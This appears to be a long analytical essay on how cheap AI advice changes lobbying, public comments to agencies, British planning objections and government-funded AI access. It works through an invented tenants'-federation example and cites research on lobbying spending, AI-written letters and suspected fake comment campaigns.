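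The lobbyist can do better by matching the staff's effort, adding an hour of work for each hour they spend on housing. If they still spend 20 hours, the lobbyist again gives 20, and housing gets 40. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this arrangement, because a draft amendment achieves nothing until the staff work on it and the legislator uses her position and contacts to promote it. An attractive offer may also draw staff away from other issues.

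Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who challenge agencies' decisions about how to apply a law, since such challenges take a lot of work and bring legislators little reward. If the state housing department failed to enforce the rehousing rule, the representative might pursue the matter only if somebody else did the groundwork.

Lobbyists can distort a legislature's priorities without bribery by helping legislators with their work. *A model of political corruption* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) reproduces a summary of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's concern that legislators arrive in Washington with several causes, need help with all of them, and end up spending more time on those that moneyed interests also support. Suppose a legislator cares equally about protecting tenants and about tax credits for builders, and gives each 50 staff hours. If the builders' lobbyists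 match her hours and nobody helps with tenant protection, the tax credits get 100 hours and tenant protection gets 50.

AI advisors can do much of the analysis and drafting that lobbyists give legislators for free. In a simple example, a legislator's staff spends 50 hours on tenant protection and 50 on tax credits for builders. The builders' lobbyists add one hour of work for each staff hour, and the tenants' federation adds none, so the tax credits get twice as many hours. If a chatbot let the federation add half an hour for each staff hour, tenant protection would get 75 hours. But if the builders used AI to raise their contribution to three hours per staff hour, the tax credits would get 200, and the ratio would grow from 2 to about 2.7. The legislator's staff could also use AI themselves, which would help with issues that no lobbyist subsidises.

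### Who can afford to help

Organisations spent a record $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). They paid $2.84 billion to outside firms, 26 per cent more than in 2024, and spent the rest on in-house lobbyists. The Hilltop (2026) reports that 15,768 organisations disclosed lobbying that year, up from 14,061.

Most lobbying money comes from business. The political scientist Lee Drutman calculated the split in *What we get wrong about lobbying and corruption* (Good Authority, 2015), and also found that companies reported spending more on lobbying than the combined budgets of the House and Senate. The political scientists Schlozman, Verba and Brady and their co-authors counted the organisations active in US national politics for Brookings' *Louder Chorus -- Same Accent*. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes corporate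 tax cuts, counted tax lobbyists for *Corporate Tax Lobbyists Swarmed Capitol Hill*.

| What the researchers counted | Business | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reported lobbying spending, about 2015 (Good Authority) | About 80% | Unions and groups for consumers or taxpayers spent $1 for every $34 from business |
| The 100 organisations that spent most, about 2015 (Good Authority) | 95 | 5 |
| Organisations active in Washington, 1991–2011 (Brookings) | A majority in every year studied | Public interest and identity groups never reached 10% together, and groups for the less privileged never exceeded 3% |
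| Lobbyists working on tax, 2024 (Public Citizen) | Over 85% | Under 15% |

If Drutman's proportions still held in 2025, business spent about $4.2 billion, while unions, consumer groups and taxpayer groups together spent about $125 million. Public Citizen counted a lobbyist once for each client, so its figure measures how much representation clients bought, not how many people they hired.

Many people have no organisation to represent them. Of the more than 14,000 organisations active in Washington in 2011, barely a quarter had members of any kind, and fewer than half of those had individuals as members, so at most one organisation in eight had individual members. A chatbot can make a tenants' federation more effective, but tenants in a state without one have nobody to send to the capitol.

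### Whether the richer side wins

Spending more does not reliably win a particular dispute. For the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly selected federal issues over four years and found that the side with more money was hardly more likely to get its way. One reason is that most sides were coalitions of rich and poor groups. Another is that existing policy already reflected earlier contests, in which the wealthy may have had the advantage, and on about 60 per cent of the issues it did not change at all.

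Drutman accepts that money doesn't predict single outcomes, but argues that it matters in the aggregate. A company with many lobbyists can work on dozens of issues at once, and one tax break may pay for a decade of lobbying. The company may face no organised opposition. When Drutman asked 60 corporate lobbyists to name their leading opponent on a current issue, none named a union or a public interest group. Baumgartner and Leech likewise found in lobbying disclosures that many issues had almost no rival groups active, while a few attracted hundreds of lobbyists. An AI advisor could make the most difference on issues with only one active side, because legislators would otherwise have no analysis from the other side.

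Advocacy groups sometimes do well despite their small budgets. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) draws on histories of American policy in which broad advocacy groups were at least as involved in significant changes as business interests. Unions had less success, and business was more involved in some fields, such as energy and finance. However, histories of major changes leave out the proposals that lobbyists quietly stopped, and the corporate lobbyists in Drutman's work said their main purpose was to protect against policy changes.

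The best-known evidence of unequal influence on policy comes from a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked of Americans between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated the separate effects of the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. The views of the well-off and of business groups predicted policy, while those of middle-income people had almost no independent effect. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five well-off people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

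Critics replied that the rich and the middle class rarely want different things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about nine in ten of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have "democracy by coincidence" and no influence of their own.

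Their answer matters to anyone who thinks that citizens need equal opportunity for influence, but researchers can still hardly separate the influence of two groups that usually agree. The evidence on organised business is easier to connect to AI advice than the evidence on rich individuals. Gilens doubted that interest groups explained the influence of the affluent, noting that the most powerful groups include unions and the retirees' organisation AARP as well as the Chamber of Commerce. A reply in Boston Review objected that he had overlooked how far organised interests as a whole favour the well-off.

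### Which parts of the work AI makes cheap

*Monitoring* is probably the easiest part of lobbying to automate, because bills and committee agendas are public. In an early test, the legal researcher John Nay (2023) asked an OpenAI model whether particular congressional bills were relevant to particular companies. It was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always answering "not relevant" and 52 per cent for the previous model. Today's models are far better, and the lobbying-software company Quorum advertised agents to its clients on the same page as its *2025 U.S. Lobbying Trends* (2025). A tenants' federation could have a free chatbot read each week's new housing bills, but the federation would still learn of a bill only when it was published, whereas a well-connected lobbyist may hear about it while the sponsor is deciding what to include.

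*Research and drafting* have become much easier too. The organiser can ask a chatbot to compare rehousing laws in ten states and turn the best one into a bill, much as Kingsland's city manager turned another county's rules into an ordinance. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* predicts that AI will also make citizen-initiated laws cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting, but raises the concern that they will involve less deliberation. For a legislator's allies, the larger gain is in arriving with a proposal that somebody has thought through, since members can already use the legislature's professional drafters for free.

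*Modelling a bill's effects* is easy when the data are public. An AI advisor can combine census figures on rents with the number of homes that developers have demolished to estimate how many households the rule would cover. Estimating whether the rule would stop construction also requires profit figures, which the developers hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rehousing costs $30,000 per household, or $1.8 million for the tenant's block of sixty flats. If the tower would make a profit of $12 million, the rule would take 15 per cent of it and the developer would probably still build. If the profit would be only $2 million, the rule might stop the project. The trade association can tell legislators that margins are thin, and the federation's chatbot cannot check this because it has no access to the developers' accounts. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring developers to disclose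 their figures before it relied on them.

*Finding sympathetic legislators* mostly requires reading public records of votes, speeches and donations. In 2025 the British government announced Parlex, an AI tool that helps officials search decades of parliamentary debate. An organiser could do a rougher version of this search with a chatbot. It would be worth doing because, on Hall and Deardorff's account, a group's help is useful only to legislators who already share its aims. But a good head count also depends on knowing who is privately wavering and who would vote for the bill if the committee chair dropped his objection, which she would have to learn from conversations.

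AI makes it easy to send many meeting requests, but legislators have no more hours than before, so meetings remain scarce. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the supporters as political donors. Some other experiments with congressional offices have found no such advantage. If AI increases the number of requests, offices will need some way to choose among them, and donations or a familiar name could easily become more important.

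### What small groups could gain

Hall and Deardorff's account predicts that legislators will give access to like-minded groups even when the groups can't offer campaign money or votes. Many think tanks and public interest groups already get meetings this way, because legislators need their expertise. If Hall and Deardorff are right, better analysis can by itself get the tenants' federation a meeting, at least with a representative who already agrees with it. AI advice may therefore help such groups gain access as well as do research.

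A fall in the price of analysis should also matter more to small groups than to large companies. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) adds up several kinds of political effort by S&P 500 companies, including lobbying, campaign contributions, politically motivated charity and the value of political connections. In 2015–16 the total averaged about $7 million per company, or 0.05 per cent of revenue. A company that spends so little of its revenue on politics could presumably already buy as much analysis as it found useful, whereas the tenants' federation could not.

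Small groups have the most to lose from AI's mistakes, however, because they rely more on their credibility. Legislators and journalists tend to trust research from public interest groups more than research from companies with a financial stake. If the federation's report on rehousing cites a law that does not exist, the trade association will make sure every committee member knows, and the federation has no campaign contributions or long-standing relationships to make up for the lost trust. A trade association can pay experts to check its reports. An afternoon with a sympathetic law professor may help the federation more than a better AI subscription.

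Legislative staff are beginning to get AI advisors. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer the assistant to as many as 6,000 of them. Access could make understaffed offices less reliant on lobbyists. But staff might instead use the assistant mainly to get through the extra material that lobbyists now send, and so be no more independent than before. Researchers could compare the bills that members introduced before and after their offices got access, to see whether offices with AI take up more issues that no lobbyist is promoting. This would be a better test of independence than the number of staff with accounts.

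Better analysis may improve a bill's chances more than it seems to, because gains at each stage of the process multiply. Suppose the rehousing bill must pass a committee, two chambers and the governor, with a 60 per cent chance at each stage. Its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. If the federation's work raises the chance at each stage to 70 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 24 per cent. The trade association has an easier task, since it only has to stop the bill once. If it halved the 70 per cent chance at one stage, the overall chance would fall to about 12 per cent, cancelling the federation's whole gain.

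Earlier technology gives some reason for caution. Schlozman, Verba and Brady found no evidence that the internet and social media had made citizens' voices more equal. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the internet made it easier to publish an opinion or join a campaign, which educated people were already more likely to do, but it didn't write a policy analysis for people who had never learned how.

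### Where the advantage could move

If everybody can produce good analysis, lobbyists may compete more on things AI cannot supply, such as connections to politicians. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 and found that many changed subjects when the politicians they knew moved to different committees. Expertise in an issue earned lobbyists some extra money, but connections to politicians earned them considerably more.

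Recent revenue figures fit this pattern, as the firms that grew fastest in 2025 were those close to President Trump. Bloomberg Government reports that Ballard Partners, whose former employees include the White House chief of staff, more than quadrupled its revenue to $88 million. Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner hunts with the president's son, went from about $70,000 to $22 million. Brian Ballard, who founded Ballard Partners, credited much of its growth to tax and trade. Lobbying disclosures mentioning trade rose by 42 per cent as companies tried to influence the new tariffs.

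The boom doesn't show that AI moved the advantage from analysis to access. The tariffs alone gave companies a good reason to hire people who could reach the White House, and Trump's way of governing made personal contacts unusually valuable. Growth was also uneven. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* describes record revenue at some firms and declines at others in the third quarter of 2026. Still, the figures show that clients will pay heavily for access even when analysis is cheaper than ever, and tenants can't get the same access by using a better chatbot.

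Companies have some power that doesn't show up in spending figures. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a company can influence a legislator by threatening to fund a challenger, and if the threat works, the company never has to spend the money. An AI advisor can help the representative's allies answer the developers' arguments, but it can't help them answer a threat like this, which is bargaining in Eriksen's sense.

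Opponents copying each other's tools will not always even out the advantages of AI in lobbying, because lobbying does not always have two sides. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue that in elections, a technology that helps one side in one year tends to help the other side in the next. But if developers use agents to insert a favourable clause into a tax bill and no tenants' group is watching, there is no opponent to copy them. A free monitoring service that alerted existing groups to such clauses would help, and it would cost far less than giving every group its own lobbyist.

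Nobody knows yet how much lobbyists use AI or what it has changed. American disclosure forms list clients, issues, agencies contacted and payments, but not the tools lobbyists use. AI may also make the existing figures less reliable. According to Bloomberg Government, people have to register if they contact officials at least twice and spend at least 20 per cent of their time on paid lobbying, including research and preparation. A consultant who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week preparing for and holding meetings with legislators is at 25 per cent and has to register. If AI agents do 4 hours of that preparation and she fills the time with other work, her share falls to 15 per cent, and she can drop off the public record while holding the same meetings with better briefing papers.

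## Letters, public comments and objections to officials

Suppose the legislature passes the rehousing bill. The state housing department must then write the detailed rule, including whether "within a mile" is measured in a straight line or along a walking route. It invites *public comments*, written submissions that an agency must consider before it decides. Most members of the tenants' federation will never meet a lobbyist, but any of them can send a comment, write to a representative or object to a planning application. AI has made all three much easier for both tenants and developers.

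### What a letter used to show

An official can learn from a letter both the sender's reasons and how much the sender cares. Kreps and Kriner (2023) explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that because most citizens know little about any particular policy, legislators have good reason to respond most to the people who feel strongly about it. Mail helped legislators identify them, because few people would spend an evening writing about something that hardly mattered to them.

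Economists call this kind of evidence a *signal*. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability because more able people need less effort to get one. Likewise, a letter is evidence of strong feeling only if people who care little would not make the effort to write it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people live near the tower. A hundred care about it a great deal and would spend up to six hours to be heard, while the other 900 would spend up to half an hour. Sixty of the hundred write easily and need three hours for a good letter, and the other forty would need ten. Without AI, a councillor receives sixty letters, all from people who care a great deal. With AI, anyone can write a good letter in fifteen minutes, so all 1,000 people write, and the councillor can't tell which hundred letters come from the people who care a great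 deal.

The forty people who used to stay silent have gained something, because sending a letter used to depend on ease of writing as well as strength of feeling. But the councillor still has only ten hours for reading, which was enough for the sixty letters she used to get, at ten minutes each. If she now picks sixty at random, she will read about six from people who care a great deal, including two or three from the forty who find writing hard. She might instead start with letters from people she knows, consultants and associations. If there are fifty of those, she has time for only ten of the other 950, so an unknown tenant has about a 1 per cent chance of having a letter read carefully.

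AI weakens a letter as evidence of the writer's feelings much more than it weakens the letter's reasons. If a tenant points out that a relocation scheme covers only forty-eight of the sixty flats, the council can check this whoever wrote the letter. The people who stand to lose the most are those who had no special argument and wrote to show that they cared.

### Letters to legislators

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones. As they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

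Legislators replied to the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than to emails written by people. The rates were almost identical for gun control and health policy, and the gap was about four points for policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who said she was a single father.

Replying takes an office little effort, so the experiment shows that staff found the emails credible, but not that the emails would have changed a vote. It also took place when hardly anyone expected a constituent's letter to come from a machine, as staff now do. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) reports that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office involve some form of AI. Today's models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but when a tenant writes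 a fluent letter without help, staff may now suspect that she didn't write it.

### Whose comments change a rule

American agencies have to consider what commenters say, but they do not count comments like votes. A court can overturn a rule if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the comments. Even so, in a 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies changed rules to suit business commenters but not other groups.

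Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, argue that much of the inequality arises before an agency reads anything. They divided rules from 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency into separate obligations, such as a pollution threshold or a reporting deadline. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the others, but within a single rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to rely on. It revised obligations that drew opposition about as often as those that drew support, which suggests it was not adding up the comments for and against. Fan and Yao conclude that the important difference is who has the resources to find, understand and contest a particular obligation. They had to guess from comments' titles whether the sender was an organisation, so their evidence about types of commenter is weaker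 than their evidence about obligations.

If they are right, an AI advisor could help the tenants' federation where it is weakest. It can read a 200-page proposal and find the sentence that lets developers offer cash instead of a flat. Specific suggestions also seem to have some effect. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies since 2016 and used AI to match them with the rules that followed. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they later modified and 26 per cent of those matched to provisions they added, although an agency may sometimes have planned the same wording anyway.

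Chatbots are less good at deciding what to say. When Spangher and colleagues asked several models how proposed rules should change, only 18 to 30 per cent of the feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with few citations and little of the personal experience that people supplied. Most of them also agreed more with government and industry than with labour unions. They agreed with up to 68 per cent of the claims in government comments but as little as 26 per cent of the unions' claims, and telling a model to play a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. A federation that asks a chatbot what to say about the rehousing rule may therefore get a comment closer to the government's view than its own. It would probably do better to tell the chatbot what happened in the block and ask which clause is relevant, but the benchmark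 did not test that.

### Comment campaigns

Organisers flooded officials with comments before good AI was available. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet regulations, one campaign generated more than 8 million comments and a college student generated 7 million on the other side. Kreps and Kriner note that the manipulation was easy to detect because only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model could have worded each comment differently, making the manipulation harder to detect.

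In the best-known recent case, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to switch to electric ones. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while its proposals usually attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He did not say who had paid for the campaign.

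The evidence that AI swayed the vote is weaker than the headline suggests. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. The agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and got five replies. Two people had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of emails sent without permission could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge and, by Klink's account, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. But the vote was close, so the emails would have needed to persuade only a few members to change the result.

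Similar disputes have followed elsewhere. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports on the funding of a group that fought a similar rule around San Francisco and claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. Takemura writes that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving many seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy.

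The most detailed figures come from New Mexico, where Attorney General Raúl Torrez examined all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*).

| Comments | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, with mostly out-of-state phone numbers |
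| Mostly opposed to the permit | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

Torrez did not claim to know who had sent any of them, and no one has established that AI wrote the comments in New Mexico or Southern California. The documented problem in these campaigns is false or doubtful identity, and organisers can misuse a list of names with or without a chatbot. AI can vary the wording, which removes the repeated text that exposed earlier campaigns.

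There is better evidence of AI writing in ordinary people's correspondence. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of submissions. The cases include comments on Japan's energy plan and on environmental assessments in Germany. In almost all of them, people had an AI write the text and did everything else by hand, and most seemed to be acting in good faith. The paper includes only cases where somebody blamed AI, so it cannot show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused.

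### Planning objections in Britain

Objector, the £45 British service, ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact. According to Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn*, it also makes videos meant to influence councillors. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process while opposing a proposed mosque conversion. Other campaigners recommend ChatGPT instead, and Planning Portal relays one description of it as like "having a planning solicitor at your fingertips".

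These tools help people oppose new buildings more effectively, but opponents are not always the weaker side. A tenant facing eviction could use Objector, and so could homeowners who want to keep a block of social housing off their street. The families who would live in that block don't know it yet, so they have no reason to buy a £45 letter in its favour. Cheap objections may therefore narrow the gap in influence between residents and developers but widen the gap between current and future residents.

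British officials object to the length of complaints as much as to their number. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian, cites an organisation of local government lawyers as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and that the longest known one is about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign cases that do not apply in Britain. Staff still have to look for a real grievance in each letter, so one produced in minutes can take them hours to check.

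### Who loses

Residents who can write a good letter but have no money or connections lose the most attention from officials, while those who could never write one gain a little. Both groups now depend on officials choosing to read letters from strangers.

A volunteer with a chatbot can now write hundreds of different letters in an afternoon, so groups that used to pay for letter campaigns have in principle lost an advantage. But those groups were also paying to reach people willing to send letters. CiviClick said it contacted more than half a million people from its own database to get its 20,000 messages, or about one message for every 25 people. A tenants' group has no such list. If officials stop trusting letters, a company can still use its lobbyists, but many letter-writers have no alternative.

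Large organisations of people with little money may suffer too. A union relies more on its members than on money, and sending many letters is one way to show how many of them agree. If 5,000 union members each send a sincere letter, an official who has heard about the Southern California case may assume that somebody paid for the letters.

### What officials do about the volume

In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) argues that modern governments limit demand by making their procedures hard to use, often deliberately. Now that AI makes the procedures easier, he worries that governments will panic and suppress demand in ways that hurt those who need help most. Of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had added obstacles in 14, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Obstacles are the quickest to introduce and have worked in earlier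 surges in demand, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

*Fees* require senders to spend money on a letter, as they once had to spend time. Australia has considered bringing back charges for freedom-of-information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones. Suppose the tenant would give six hours to be heard but can spare only $20, while the homeowner is mildly interested and would pay $60. A $50 fee would exclude the tenant and admit the homeowner, so the official would learn more about the senders' incomes than about how much they cared.

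*Restricted channels* can also exclude people. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over access to environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 and now takes them only by post or through a web form with a word limit. *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (TheStory.ie, 2026) includes internal messages in which one official said some appeals were so long that staff risked missing something. Others worried about accessibility, and one doubted the change would help, since people can paste AI text into a form. The office says its access officer will help people with disabilities.

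The word limit is easier to defend than the loss of email. A 200-page submission takes as long to read as a hundred two-page ones, so a limit mostly restrains the people who use the most staff time, much as a three-minute speaking slot does. People who struggle to be brief can ask a free chatbot to shorten their drafts, though a very tight limit would still hurt those with complicated cases.

*Identity checks* address false names directly. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services because these let an agency limit how often each person submits and fill in details it already holds. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after the reports of fraud, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026), and Torrez asked the department to set aside the comments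 he had flagged until it could verify them. Rough checks can exclude real people, though. Seventeen internet addresses might belong to seventeen people running software, but they might include a library or a community centre where people without computers went for help. A tenant may be afraid to criticise her landlord under a verified name unless the agency checks names without publishing them.

*AI sorting* lets officials deal with more text without turning anyone away. In a British trial, an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the government's account of its own project. Five more planning authorities then saved around 90 per cent of the time. The tool's developers point out in University of Liverpool's *The government wants local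 authorities to embrace AI* that human readers are biased too, since they may give some submissions more weight and remember the most recent ones best. In the invented example, a sorter could process all 1,000 letters, including those from the forty people who find writing hard.

Time saved is a poor measure of whether the summary was fair. An AI sorter could reduce the neighbour's story about his dialysis clinic to one more entry under "transport". If it shared the slant that Spangher and colleagues found in chatbots, it might also summarise a union's points less faithfully than an employer's. At least seven US agencies already use AI to help analyse comments. Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology. An agency could check its sorter by adding test comments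 that make the same point in planning jargon and in plain speech, then seeing whether both reach the summary.

*Weighing comments by content* instead of count removes much of the reward for flooding, because 20,000 versions of one argument then count as one. It favours people who can find a good argument. That was once a serious objection on grounds of equality, but it matters less if a free chatbot can help them find one. The greater drawback is that the union's 5,000 letters also count as one argument, so the official no longer learns how many people are affected or how strongly they feel.

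Officials could find out how many people hold a view by asking them. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* proposes polling a representative group of residents and replacing free-form letters with structured questions about matters such as roads and design. A random sample gives tenants and homeowners the same chance of selection, whatever advisors they have. But a poll is a poor guide to how strongly people feel, because it counts someone who is about to lose her flat and someone with a passing opinion equally. Kreps and Kriner also suggest more town meetings, where officials can hear directly from the people who care most. Those meetings favour people with free evenings, though a council could reduce that problem by paying for childcare and holding some meetings in the tenants' building.

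## Publicly provided AI advisors

The tenant has used a free chatbot to prepare for a hearing and an eviction case, and to write a comment on the rehousing rule. The chatbot's owner can change its limits, advertisements or answers at any time. A government could instead provide or pay for AI advisors for every citizen, which is called *public provision*. The usual aim is a *floor*, a minimum quality and quantity of advice for everyone, with no limit on what people can buy beyond it. Governments can give people an allowance to spend with any company, buy them a commercial subscription, fund a national service, or build open models that other people turn into advisors.

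### An allowance to spend with any company

Frazier wants the US Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which he calls the Token Floor. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI companies. People could use their allowance with any certified company, for example for legal help, translation or business planning, and could switch companies. Frazier suggests funding this with a levy on the revenue of the largest AI developers, or with money from the Universal Service Fund, which telecommunications companies pay into and which already supports broadband.

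The cost would depend on how many people used their allowance. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so covering about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $64 billion a year at retail prices. The Universal Service Fund collects around $8 billion a year, which would give each adult only about $2.50 a month even if Congress took all of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 per cent tax on its use of AI tokens. A tax at that rate would have to apply to $640 billion of sales to raise $64 billion. But the Treasury would pay less than retail, and unused allowances would cost almost nothing. If a quarter of adults used theirs in full, the retail cost would be about $16 billion.

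Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a related idea in 2024, called *universal basic compute*. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model such as GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it. Frazier thinks the idea deserves exploration but objects that it would give a single private company too much control. The right to sell also raises a problem for political equality. If the tenant is behind on her rent, she may sell her share, and the developer is an obvious buyer. She would be better off financially, but she would have fewer agents at the next hearing and the developer would have more. Democracies ban vote selling partly for this reason.

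Cash payments have the same problem, because many people would sensibly spend the money on something other than an AI advisor. A bill published by Senator Sanders's office quotes an OpenAI proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The bill's model is Alaska's oil fund, which paid a yearly dividend of between $1,000 and $3,284 per person from 2022 to 2025. Even the smallest of those payments would cover four years of an AI subscription at $20 a month.

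Congress could ban the sale of tokens but still let people donate them to an association, much as Seattle lets residents donate campaign vouchers to local candidates but not sell them. If all sixty households in the tenant's block gave a $20 monthly allowance to their tenants' association, the association would have $1,200 a month. At ChatGPT's current prices, this would pay for two of the most expensive personal plans with $200 left over. Households can't combine separate free accounts in this way.

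### Malta's subscriptions

Malta's government gives people subscriptions to existing commercial products. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Maltese citizens could get ChatGPT Plus free for a year after completing a University of Malta course on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) adds that residents also qualify and that people enrol through the country's online identity system. Participants must be at least 14 and take three courses, on AI fundamentals, everyday life and learning. They can choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead of ChatGPT Plus.

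In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. Malta has about 540,000 inhabitants, so roughly 6 per cent had earned a subscription after half a year. Completions had slowed from about 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 a week after that. Nearly two-thirds of applicants had finished, and many more people had never applied than had started the course and dropped out.

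The public cannot judge whether the deal is good value, because neither side has disclosed what Malta pays. The Next Web estimated that subscriptions for every resident would cost about $130 million a year at retail prices. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that an opposition member of parliament asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, for a copy of the agreement. He refused to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let the member read it in confidence.

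The subscription also ends after a year. The first people to finish will start to lose theirs in the spring of 2027 unless they pay or the government extends the scheme. Rezoning, an eviction and a new state law can together take several years, so a tenant with a one-year subscription like Malta's might lose her better advisor halfway through.

Malaysia has announced a smaller scheme of the same kind, which will give free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026).

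### South Korea's national service

The South Korean government is paying domestic companies to build a free service called AI for All. According to 정 (2026), *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*, the project aims to narrow the gap in AI use and, in the long run, give every citizen an AI agent. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 2 December that the companies were doing final reviews. As of 5 December the service had not launched, and only people connected with the project could use a test version.

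The science ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants (Nam 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The telecommunications companies SK Telecom and KT lead two of the groups, and Kakao, which owns the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. Together the groups receive 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, and the government will cover part of their running costs from 2027.

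South Korea has about 51 million people, so 512 chips come to about one for every 100,000. If each chip produced 5,000 tokens a second all day, it would produce 432 million tokens a day, or about 4,300 per person, which is roughly 3,000 words. That is plenty for a few questions, but an agent that used a million tokens to search ten years of council minutes would use up one person's share for about 230 days. The real limit will be looser, because most people won't use the service every day and the companies have chips of their own. Still, a service of this size can offer everybody a chatbot much more easily than it can offer them thirty agents each.

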